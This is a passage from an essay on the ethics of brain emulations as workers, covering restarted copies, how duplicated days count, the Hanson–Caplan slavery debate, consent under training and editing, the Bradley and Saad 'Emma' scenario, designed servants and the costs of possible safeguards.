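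The worker's memories are misleading, even though nobody has lied to him. Like every other copy of the template, he starts the day remembering a fortnight's holiday and no workdays since. If asked that morning how life was going, any of the copies would describe the holiday, although there has been only one holiday and perhaps a million workdays.

As with the contract lawyers, competition would favour happy workers only where they got more done. Bostrom thinks that joyful eagerness may be the best state for most jobs, and that the emulation economy could then be "quite paradisiacal". But he considers it just as possible that workers anxiously fixated on avoiding mistakes would get more done. An insurance company that found this could store its clerks just after a warning about dismissal instead of after a holiday.

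Bostrom therefore suggests letting emulations choose oblivion if life became worse than nothing. This would do little for a clerk who will end tonight anyway, unless a ban on reloading, like the one mentioned earlier, also stopped the company from starting the same frightened snapshot tomorrow.

### Whether a thousand workdays count a thousand times

If restarted workers have good or bad days, it matters how we add them up. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks the same question about whole lives. Alice is 21 and dying, and there is just enough time to scan her brain and give her a good life as an emulation. The emulation has no contact with the outside world and runs exactly the same way every time. We could run Alice's life N times, or run the lives of N different people once each, all equally good. If each life has value V and values add up, both plans are worth N × V. Because scanning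 one brain is cheaper than scanning N, we should then run Alice again and again.

Kent finds this hard to accept. He uses "replication futility" for the view that once Alice has lived her life, running it again adds nothing. Someone might hold this view because they think identical runs amount to a single set of experiences, or because they think each run has its own set but repeating one has no value. A milder view, "replication inferiority", is that repeats add something, but less than new lives would.

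His reasons are mostly intuitions. A universe with a billion identical Alices seems to him less good than one with a billion different people. If someone promised him an extra year of life as an emulation, and then promised to run the identical year elsewhere, his gratitude for the second promise would be "at best muted". It also seems unfair to him to give Alice N lives and everyone else none. He admits that the usual reason for valuing repeats less doesn't apply. We value the eleventh orange less than the first because we get tired of oranges, but no run of Alice remembers another, and nobody outside is watching the runs.

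He then extends the argument to lives that are almost identical. A glitch that briefly changes the shade of one pixel in Alice's vision can hardly give a worthless repeat the value of a whole extra life. So any discount for identical lives must apply almost in full to very similar ones.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences. To support this "Duplication" thesis, he imagines someone about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If the copy added no pain, there would seem to be no moral objection to making it, which is very hard to believe. This is an argument against the view that identical runs are one set of experiences. It doesn't refute the view that there are two pains but the second has no moral weight, though that view is even stranger.

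Runs can be hard to count. Kent points out that we could regard one computer as several computers in parallel if we imagined dividing each of its wires. Bostrom accepts that in some cases of partial parallelism the number of experiences isn't a whole number.

Intuitions about shutting copies down support Kent's view. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai supposes that you live in one of a hundred identical simulations and that the people running them are short of money. They can either keep one for certain or accept a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and a 99% chance of losing them all. On average one simulation survives either way, but Dai prefers to keep one for certain and guesses that most people would too. A commenter repeats the earlier doubt about intuitions that evolved in a world without duplicates.

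*The Saturation View* (MacAskill, 2026) presents a theory, developed with Christian Tarsney, that falls between the two. Each additional near duplicate adds less value, but the drop is very small for the first few. In a reply to comments, MacAskill writes that an exact copy of a good life adds almost as much value as the original, and that two "bliss-clones" are a lot better than one.

No employer would pay for a thousand identical workdays, because running the day once and copying the report would produce the same work for less. Real workdays would start from the same snapshot and then diverge as each customer brought a different complaint. Whether a discount applies to them depends on how similar the days must be, and Kent has no measure of this. A thousand agents who have each dealt with forty complaints differ by more than a pixel, but by much less than a thousand strangers do.

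Even so, the size of the discount can decide whether the arrangement is good or bad. Suppose the holiday before the snapshot is worth 100 points and a workday is worth either 1 point or −1. The table gives the total for one holiday and a thousand workdays, assuming the days are similar enough for each view to apply in full.

| How repeated days count | Total if workdays are slightly pleasant | Total if workdays are slightly unpleasant |
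|---|---|---|
| Every day counts fully | 1,100 | −900 |
| Each day counts 1% less than the one before | about 200 | about 0 |
| Only one day counts | 101 | 99 |

The same rule for counting workdays has to apply whether the workers are happy or unhappy. An employer would like to count every day if its workers are happy, but only one if they are unhappy. Someone who defends the emulation economy by pointing to trillions of pleasant workdays has to accept that trillions of unpleasant ones would be a catastrophe.

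There is a better case for discounting repeated good days than repeated bad ones. Kent's examples are about which lives would be worth creating, where it makes sense to prefer variety. *Population ethics and the value of variety* suggests that amnesia frightens us partly because we would go on repeating experiences we had already had, and Miguel's trillions of cheerful mornings seem to add up to less than trillions of different ones. But a clerk's anxiety isn't milder because another clerk felt the same yesterday. A pleasant morning isn't less pleasant for being a repeat either, which makes it harder to justify treating the two differently.

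Kent also considers the objection that a life may have no value if the person living it is badly deceived about their situation. He avoids it by replacing Alice with a whole community of emulations who really interact with each other. Miguel's operators can't use this answer, since they deceive him about the date, his original and the reason they woke him.

If similar lives count for less, an employer could also reduce the moral weight of its workers by making their days more alike. Kent thinks any sensible measure may have to treat any two present-day human lives as infinitely different, and he warns that other measures could become thinly disguised attempts to dehumanize people someone dislikes. The same caution seems right for emulations. If an operator starts a thousand runs of Miguel with the same false briefing, someone who thinks identical runs are one set of experiences has to say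 that the operator deceived only one mind. That is hard to believe once the copies have gone to work in different kitchens.

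## Emulations chosen or altered to want the work

Miguel's operators lie to him because he would refuse to work if he knew the truth, but an employer could be honest with a worker who wanted the job on any terms. Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan spent nearly two months in the summer of 2016 arguing about what such a worker would be like and whether anyone would pay one.

### Would employers own their workers?

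Caplan began from Hanson's own claim that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people. He asked why they wouldn't pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", who would serve without complaint. By July he was predicting that a large majority of emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

Caplan argued that the law won't protect emulations because most people feel little sympathy for machines. He expected humans to decide at first which brains to copy and what the copies wake up to. In his view, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that you don't know what they can do, and copying removes that uncertainty. He thought human control wouldn't loosen later, because treating emulations kindly costs more as their number grows, and workers picked for docility don't rebel.

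Caplan argues that copying would let owners find out how much a worker can do. A slave-owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine-tenths of the workforce. Owners who couldn't tell a lazy worker from a weak one therefore often used rewards as well as threats. But an owner of emulations could run a few dozen copies of one person, threaten them with death, see how much they got done, and demand the same from all the other copies. Since the copies are alike, they could all meet the quota.

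This works for tasks that stay the same. Peter McCluskey, a reader who replied to Caplan's July post, doubted that most tasks would. If emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, a human owner who checks on them once a day sees each worker about once every three years of the worker's subjective time. McCluskey compared this to the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago, when owners had little idea what their sailors were doing. The owner could hire other emulations as overseers, but would then have to worry about the overseers' loyalty.

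They also disagreed about pain. Hanson said that research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine physical work. Caplan replied that the research covers workers who can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't, built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. This is only one example, and nobody knows how fast the same people would have worked without the fear. Caplan's theory depends little on pain, though. He later wrote that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend resources on frightening them.

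Docile people may not be the best workers. Hanson reports in *The Future of Slavery* that docility is associated with neuroticism, agreeableness and low openness to new experience. Of these, only agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs today. He adds in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like. Caplan moves too quickly from docility to having no personality when he calls it silly to talk about emulations' love lives or religion, since many people who never argue with their boss fall in love and go to church.

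### What an owner could keep

Hanson's main economic argument, which he had already given to io9, is that "slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence". According to an encyclopedia article at Econlib, a slave-owner's income was the slave's output minus the cost of subsistence, maintenance and management. In the earlier example, a hired contract lawyer earns about $12,000 a year and her hardware costs $10,000. An owner could keep about $2,000 a year before paying for guards. If owned lawyers did a sixth less work than hired ones, the owner would make no profit.

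But Hanson allows that wages might be up to four times the running cost. At that level an owner could keep up to $30,000 a year, which would pay for a lot of guarding. His argument therefore works well for the poorest emulations but is much weaker for those with scarce skills.

His claim that willing workers produce more is also weaker than it looks. Econlib's *Jeff Hummel on the Wealth of Slaves and Slave Owners* reports that economic historians now agree that slavery slightly increased the American South's output of cotton and other products. Owners could force people to do work that no employer could have afforded to pay them for. According to an article from Chicago Booth, $100 a year was generally not enough to persuade freed people to return to gang labour after emancipation, although slaves had produced only about $60 a year for their owners. The study behind these figures, *One Giant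 Leap*, values emancipation at the equivalent of a 4% to 35% rise in American productivity. It calls slavery inefficient because it counts the costs to the enslaved, which an owner has no reason to do.

A better argument for Hanson's side is that employers of emulations would seldom need force. Cotton planters needed millions of different people, most of whom would have refused. An employer of emulations needs only one or two people to copy, and can probably find someone like Ana, whose copies work for $500 a year above cost. Force would then be profitable only in jobs so bad that no capable person in eight billion would accept them, which are also the jobs in which slavery would be most cruel.

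Hanson describes four ways of controlling a worker. Under full control, as in a mine or a galley, the owner dictates every action and often uses pain. Under mixed control, the worker decides the details and keeps some of the income. Under debt, the worker chooses the job but owes repayments. Under ransom, the worker or their friends buy the rights back. He thinks full control suits few complex jobs, and concludes that "Debt should be good enough." But by his own account, most of the 0.3% of people who are now in slavery are in debt bondage, and a worker who can't easily change jobs is more like a slave. A copy that starts life owing money for its own hardware and earns a subsistence wage would find it hard to change jobs, because it could hardly afford a week off to look for a better employer.

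Hanson also argues that slaves were historically usually a minority, about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) objected that some statements in Hanson's review of this history are wrong and others disputable. The figure for the South is certainly too low, since the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as slaves. But the percentages matter less for emulations than they did for humans. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery and someone enslaved "even one productive em", its copies could fill a whole slave sector.

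Much therefore depends on Caplan's first step, about sympathy and the law. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answers that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment, unless someone is scanning people against their will. That is a good reason to think emulations would start out free, but it doesn't protect them from whoever holds their files twenty years later. Hanson admits he can't offer much assurance that attitudes wouldn't change. Caplan expects people to treat emulations worse than other mammals, more like characters in a video game, and cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* as support. A reader pointed out that one could also find stories in which people feel terrible about hurting a robot.

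Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious. If they wouldn't be, he thinks his scenario would be a great outcome, with humans fabulously rich and nobody hurt. Someone who thinks emulations would be conscious has reason to dread it.

Caplan's point about docility doesn't depend on ownership, so it holds even though he hasn't shown that most emulations would be slaves. An employer that can find people who will never quit gets most of what an owner would get, without breaking any law against slavery.

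### Finding, training and editing

An employer can look for someone who already wants the work, train someone to want it, or edit an emulation to want it.

The employer found Ana by asking many people, and nobody altered her mind to make her say yes. Because she was selected for saying yes, her answer is poor evidence that the job is good for her, as with the contract lawyers, but it is still her answer. The people who may have a complaint are those who said no. If the employer interviews candidates by starting a copy of each and deleting the copies that refuse, finding a one-in-a-thousand candidate means starting and deleting about 999 others. At ten minutes each, the hardware to run them all would cost $190.

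Training changes people, as any job does. Suppose Carla, who wants $60,000 a year above cost, agrees to a month of coaching that she can stop at any time. If she comes to enjoy contract law and asks for less money, her new taste is as much her own as any other acquired taste. Now suppose the trainer resets her whenever she comes out unwilling, tries a different course, and stops at the first version of her that agrees. Each course might be harmless, but Carla has refused many times, and the trainer has used her refusals only to rule out courses.

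Editing can change an emulation's attitudes without the lessons. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele about two graduate students. Ann is industrious. Beth isn't, but she is thriving in her own way. The dean hypnotises Beth until her psychology matches Ann's. Although the two women now think and behave alike, it is natural to say that Ann runs her own life and that the dean has severely damaged Beth's ability to run hers. An employer who edited Carla to have Ana's attitude to money would be doing what the dean did. The edited Carla might say she was delighted, but the edit produced that delight, so it can't count as permission for the edit. Permission would have had to come from Carla before the edit, when she still wanted $60,000.

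Carla might ask for the edit. People already take drugs to lose their taste for alcohol, and a lawyer bored by contracts might well want to find them fascinating. It is hard to object if Carla will live with the change herself and can undo it. But if she orders it for a copy and keeps her own tastes, she is in much the same position as the original in Karnofsky's hotel, agreeing to something that somebody else will have to live with.

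A reasonable test of consent is whether the employer would have accepted a refusal from this person. Ana's interview and Carla's month of coaching both pass. Repeated resets fail, even though the trainer never edited the emulation's brain directly, and so does an edit the emulation didn't ask for. Consent therefore stops counting at the point in training when the trainer starts discarding refusals.

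### Emma and the ten challenges

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad (2025) imagine a worker named Emma, an emulation that a company called OpenMind builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Because she is an average of many brains, she begins in confusion. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and she needs about another million before she can think coherently.

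OpenMind then makes her safe and useful. It tricks her into thinking she has escaped, watches what she does, and erases her memory and adjusts her brain if it dislikes the result. It attaches stress, anxiety or fear to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. For office work, it keeps restoring her to the state of having just woken from a nap after a nice vacation. It also makes her averse to reflecting on her own values. This goes on for about ten million subjective years before the first customers can use her, and testing groups of her copies takes another ten billion. At the running cost used earlier, those ten billion years would cost $100 trillion, so the story assumes much cheaper computing. Bradley and Saad use the story to show how many wrongs a company could commit without wanting to be cruel, and they don't offer it as a forecast.

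They count ten ways in which OpenMind wrongs Emma: creating her for its own purposes, destroying versions of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities, and denying her any say in the rules she lives under. The challenge in each case is to avoid the wrong or justify it. The company also faces a "meta-challenge", which is to show that there are no other serious wrongs that nobody has thought of, including kinds of suffering that humans can't imagine.

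Of the challenges, destruction bears most directly on short jobs. OpenMind regularly deletes copies of Emma and keeps nothing of them. The company might claim self-defence, since a badly behaved emulation could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad answer that many of the deleted versions were too confused to threaten anyone, and that the company knowingly created whatever danger there was. An employer who deleted a resentful spur would have similar trouble claiming self-defence. The charge is weaker for spurs in one respect, because the original lives on with nearly all of the spur's memories, while nobody carries on from the deleted versions of Emma. How much weaker depends on which of the views of survival discussed earlier one accepts.

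They point out that the company has to make Emma suffer loneliness, betrayal and bereavement to test whether she stays loyal through them. It could monitor her for signs of pain, but its incentive is to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself.

Deception comes from a similar need. To learn how workers behave when nobody is watching, an employer has to convince them that nobody is. Hanson's hidden tests of spurs have the same purpose, but his emulations agree beforehand to spend some of their time in tests, much as employees today often accept random drug tests. Emma never agreed to any of it, and the company deceives her about her whole life.

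A salary wouldn't stop the company from exploiting Emma either. She couldn't look for another employer or easily get at the money, and the company shaped her opinion of the job. Bradley and Saad compare this to paying prisoners for their labour, which is better than not paying them but doesn't make the arrangement fair.

OpenMind could try to make up for how it treats Emma by giving her a great deal of pleasure. But the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her in the nose. Generosity to a later copy also does nothing for the copies already deleted. The company might argue instead that its rivals would treat emulations even worse. But if every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race they feared.

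For the company to get Emma's consent, somebody would have to consent to the process that produces it, and at that stage nobody is able to. Bradley and Saad add that we demand much better evidence of consent from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than from someone having a routine operation for their own benefit. Emma's work is more like the kidney donation, so it would require the stronger evidence.

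Much of this would not apply to a faithful emulation of Ana. She would already have a coherent mind and be willing to draft contracts, so nobody would need to frighten her into it. This gives employers a good moral reason to find willing people rather than make them. But the first attempts to emulate Ana would probably go wrong, and a damaged copy of her might wake up in the same state as the early Emma.

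Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would put the burden on the company to justify all this, because we would never let an airline take risks that large with its passengers. They make the same argument about near-future AI systems. They would prefer a moratorium until somebody has a plan, if governments could agree to it. Failing that, they tentatively suggest bans on particular designs, research into which systems have interests, legal protection, and a tax. The tax would be calculated by multiplying how strongly a system shows signs of moral status by how badly its user treats it. Even a small tax of this kind could change an employer's choices. A one-hour spur saves $1.14 compared with an hour from a twelve-hour worker, so a tax of $1.14 on each such spur would wipe out the saving.

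### Beings made to enjoy serving

Some philosophers think it could be fine to create a willing servant from scratch. In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that makes people to order. One button makes an ordinary baby from two people's DNA, which seems no worse than IVF. Others make someone who loves mathematics or healthy greens, then someone whose greatest pleasure is making other people happy, and finally people who adore clean laundry or well-run sewers. Petersen argues that if pressing the early buttons is permissible, it is surprisingly hard to find a principled reason against pressing the later ones.

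The obvious objection is that the laundry lover isn't free. Petersen replies that none of us chose our basic desires. If evolution produced humans who loved mathematics from birth, we would call them free, and the machine could build a duplicate of one of them. It would be odd if the duplicate were less free because somebody designed it. He also gives his servants the ability to reason themselves out of their desires, as Gandhi could reason himself out of eating. If one of them stopped wanting to do laundry, it would be wrong to make it continue. If people stopped wearing clothes, we would still have to supply the laundry lovers with dirty clothes to wash.

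Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers designed it to want to dive into the Sun and send back data. It knows how it came to have this wish, approves of it, and feels ecstasy as it dissolves. As Bradley and Saad report, Schwitzgebel and Garza object that if the mission is trivial enough, Sun Probe lacks self-respect, and its makers were wrong to create it that way. They also hold that makers should leave such a being room to think about its values and change them.

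Sun Probe is the closest of these examples to a spur because it is ready to end. A spur that gives up its life to save someone an hour at the licence office seems open to the same objection. But unlike Sun Probe, a spur could reply that it isn't giving up very much, because its original will go on living the life it cares about.

Bales thinks the problem goes beyond sacrifice. The servants he imagines are happy, never do anything immoral, and may leave whenever they like. But they want a room clean only because a human wants it clean, and they have no desires unconnected with service. He compares them to the wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. We can think she isn't running her own life even if her husband doesn't force her. Bales adds that whoever creates such a being treats it as a tool, and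 that this damages its autonomy even if it wants to do the laundry for its own sake.

Petersen's best counterexample is the Labrador, which humans bred to enjoy fetching. The desire to fetch is clearly the dog's own. Bales answers that Labradors have many other desires, and often want to go on fetching long after the human wants to stop. *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) argues that the wrong lies in the makers' attitude, which is manipulative even if the servant ends up free.

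Petersen admits he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy here". He gives the feeling little weight because people have had similar feelings about those of another race or religion. Bales replies that sympathy has also driven many moral changes we are now glad of, so strong reactions aren't always prejudice.

Neither Bales nor Petersen describes the worker an employer of emulations is most likely to have. Ana has forty years of friendships, grudges and hobbies behind her, and nobody designed her to serve, so Bales's objection hardly applies to her. Petersen's defence doesn't help an employer who edits Carla, because he distinguishes his case from brainwashing someone who already wants something else, as Carla did. If the employer says the edit went so deep that it produced a new person, it has still built a servant out of Carla's memories without her permission,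 and that servant will remember wanting a different life.

### "You would not have existed otherwise"

Suppose a copy complains at the end of its only day. The employer replies that the day was pleasant, and that nobody would have made the copy except to do this job on these terms. The employer argues that the copy has no grounds for complaint, because it has had one good day instead of nothing.

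This is a version of the non-identity problem, made famous by Parfit, in which it is hard to explain how an act can wrong someone whose life is worth living and who would never have existed without it. Petersen illustrates it with Rumpelstiltskin. The miller's daughter promises him her firstborn, and without that promise she would never have married the king and had that child. If the child would rather live with Rumpelstiltskin than not exist, the promise harmed nobody, and it is hard to say why she shouldn't have made it. Petersen agrees that this is hard to believe, but he uses similar reasoning to defend creating the laundry lover, who could not have been a sculptor instead because a sculptor would have been someone else.

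The argument assumes that an act is wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off. Bales disagrees and gives the example of a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table. She may be no worse off, but he shouldn't have done it. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. Most of us think they act wrongly even if the child would rather be a slave than never have lived. Bales accepts the philosopher Doran Smolkin's explanation that you wrong people by creating them to live without one of the central goods that a flourishing life needs, such as autonomy.

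Another answer is to compare the lives rather than the people. If you could make either a sculptor with a rich life or a launderer with a thin one, it may be wrong to choose the launderer, even though neither could complain. Petersen is willing to accept this but asks what is wrong with making both. If it is always wrong to add a good life that isn't the best possible, we should stop animals from breeding. Comparing lives therefore provides no objection to an employer who would make the one-day copy in addition to everyone else.

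A copy has a simpler reply than the launderer does. By nine in the morning the copy exists, and the employer can still decide whether that same copy ends at ten, retires or stays. Ending the copy didn't bring it into existence, so it can object to being ended without objecting to having been made. The employer can say that it would never have made a copy it had to keep. Kavka's couple could say the same about their child, but nobody would conclude that the buyer may take the child.

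By the employer's own reasoning, people who never exist can't complain. A law against ending copies would therefore not wrong the copies that were never made, even if, as the employer might warn, far fewer copies would ever live. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that we would probably owe more to human-grade artificial minds than to human strangers. Similarly, parents can't excuse neglecting a child by pointing out that they brought it into the world.

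On the psychological view of survival, the employer may be wrong that the copy would not otherwise have existed. If the copy is the same person as its original, continuing on a second branch, that person would have existed without the branch. But this view also makes the copy's ending less serious, so the copy gains little by switching to it.

### What each safeguard would cost

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with the living animals while we don't know whether emulations can suffer. The same principle would give an emulated lawyer roughly the protection of a lawyer. Sandberg told Live Science that if emulation is possible, it seems plausible that an emulation "could have a mind and moral rights". But the analogy doesn't help where nothing similar happens to humans.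 *Can software suffer?*, his publisher's announcement of the paper, lists some of the questions he addresses, such as when it is appropriate to "kill" or "revive" an emulation, and what the legal and moral status is of several running in parallel.

The table compares five safeguards, using the earlier running cost of $10,000 per subjective year. The cost of continuing is the sum whose investment returns alone would pay for life at human speed, if those returns keep pace with the economy.

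| Safeguard | What it would cost | Whom it would mainly protect |
|---|---|---|
| A veto over being copied | Little, while a few capable people are willing | People who refuse, such as Carla |
| A right to continue at human speed | $1,200 per copy if the economy doubles monthly; about $216,000 if it doubles every 15 years | Copies that change their minds |
| Retirement funded with a tenth of a day's running cost | $2.74 per day worked | Copies that want a little more life |
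| A right to end one's life | Little, unless it also bars restarts | Copies with bad lives and no end in sight |
| A limit of 100 copies per person | About $1,000 per worker per year in training, plus higher wages | Less willing workers, human or emulated |

A veto doesn't improve the terms of work, because an employer can go to Ana instead. It matters most to people like the biological Acevedo, who want nobody to run their file. Each copy should have its own veto, since it may come to disagree with its original. But a veto only works if the server is secure. Gizmodo reports Sandberg's worry that people could bootleg digital minds, and one stolen file is enough to start a million workers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that open research would probably make emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if they can't.

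A right to continue would make one-hour jobs extremely expensive if most copies used it. The economy would lose less than this suggests, because employers could go back to workers who sleep. An hour of work would then need $2.28 to $3.42 of hardware instead of $1.14, and the extra spending would mean that nobody had to end after an hour against their will.

A strong right to continue would also change whom employers look for. If one copy in a hundred changed its mind, at a cost of $216,000 each time, the average cost would be $2,160 per copy, for a day's work that uses $27 of hardware. An employer could save nearly all of this by finding people who never change their minds. Employers would therefore have more reason to select for the docility that Caplan predicted. Those willing to edit their workers would also have a much stronger reason to do so, which is why the right needs to come with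 a ban on edits the worker didn't request.

Retirement funds avoid this if the employer has to pay for every copy, whatever the copy wants, because the employer then gains nothing by finding someone who would decline. If copies could waive the payment, Ana would waive it and undercut Ben. With a compulsory fund, the employer pays for an expected 1.7 days that Ana may not care about, but she can always stop early. This is the cheapest of the safeguards that give a copy more life, though it adds very little.

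If the right to end one's life covers only the copy that asks, the employer loses only a few hours of work and starts the same snapshot again. If one request barred the snapshot altogether, one clerk in a million having a bad afternoon could destroy a million dollars' worth of training, and employers would have a strong motive to stop copies from asking. A compromise would be to suspend a snapshot for an independent inquiry if more than, say, one copy in a thousand asked to stop. This would help even copies that were due to end that night, because their requests could spare the copies that would otherwise be started the next day.

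A limit on copying is the only one of the five that directly reduces the most willing people's influence on wages. In the earlier example, 80 good contract lawyers in the world would accept the worst terms, and the market needed only two of them. If there are 10,000 posts and nobody may have more than 100 copies, employers need at least 100 different lawyers, so they would have to improve the terms until another 20 agreed.
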